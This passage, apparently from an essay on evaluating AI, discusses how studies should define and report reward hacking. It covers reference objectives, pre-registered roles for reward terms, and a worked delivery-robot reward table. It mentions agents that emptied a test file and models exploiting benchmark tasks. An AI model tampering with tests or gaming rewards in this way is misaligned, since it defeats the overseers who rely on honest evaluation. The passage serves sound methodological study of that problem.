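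Economists have shown that when only some parts of a job are easy to measure, it can be better to reward those parts less. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed than its designers could give it, so that a much less reliable reward for cooperative driving has some effect. It may even be best to leave something the designers want out of the reward. A low or missing weight in a well-designed mixed reward therefore doesn't prove that the designers care little about that goal, and a reference objective copied from the reward would be wrong.

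A study of reward hacking can fix its reference objective in advance even if no specification can settle every case, because it only needs a rule for the runs it reports. For example, a team might count a run as a hack when deliveries minus energy cost fall below policy A's score. That rule doesn't cover vases, but other people can apply it to the same runs and get the same count.

This answer is good enough for comparing results, but it doesn't show that the rule is the right one. Surprises also occur within a single study. Jiang and colleagues, for example, found that their rule for choosing which runs to judge had missed agents that emptied the test file. A team in that position can add a clause to its rule, apply it to all the runs, and publish the counts under both versions. A company that deploys the robot will find this harder, because the vase may already be broken. It needs someone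 with authority to fill the gaps, as courts do for contracts. Shihab and colleagues' expert panel could rule on new cases as well as on the original objectives.

### What to report

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety in language models. They say that a defensible report of reward hacking should state:

- the unit of analysis, such as a run, a task or a single action;
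- whether the model had an opportunity to inspect the tests or the scoring code;
- the number of independent runs;
- the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit;
- whether the behaviour persists when the loophole is closed.

They also advise against pooling different kinds of hacking, such as exploiting a learned reward and tampering with tests, into one rate. Relative comparisons should come with absolute rates. In one benchmark they cite, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. Reporting only that R1-Zero did so about 23 times as often would be accurate, but it would hide how rare the behaviour was in both models.

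This list includes the reference objective only in the rule for what counts as an exploit. Ulurmak and Kurban say elsewhere that showing a gap between a proxy and its target requires an independent measurement of the target. For a mixed reward, that requirement doesn't settle which terms belong to the target, so a report also needs the return from each term, the role of each term as stated before training, and results under more than one reference objective. The table shows what these additions could look like for the delivery robot if the company had decided beforehand that the checkpoint was only a training aid.

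| Term | Role stated before training | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery: 10 | Goal | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Checkpoint: 2 per entry | Training aid | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| Energy: −0.2 per move | Goal | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| **Full mixed reward** | | 10 | 16 | 18 |
| **Goal terms only** | | 8 | −4 | 6 |

A reader who disagrees about the checkpoint, or who thinks the energy penalty should be twice as large, can recalculate the totals from the separate terms. Recording these takes almost no extra work, since the training program computes each term anyway. But they cover only what the reward contains, so if the company also wants undamaged parcels, it has to record damage separately, even if it never rewards the robot for avoiding it.

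The stated role of a reward term is useful only if the company writes it down before training, since it could otherwise pick whichever role suits the result. For each term, the company should say whether it values what the term rewards as an end in itself, what the term is meant to achieve, and what range of weights it would consider reasonable. The company can answer "not sure", in which case readers should treat verdicts that depend on that answer as provisional.

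METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show that reporting results under several rules can be informative. But the delivery company should also name one objective as the main one before training. Otherwise it could calculate several hacking rates and put the lowest in the headline.
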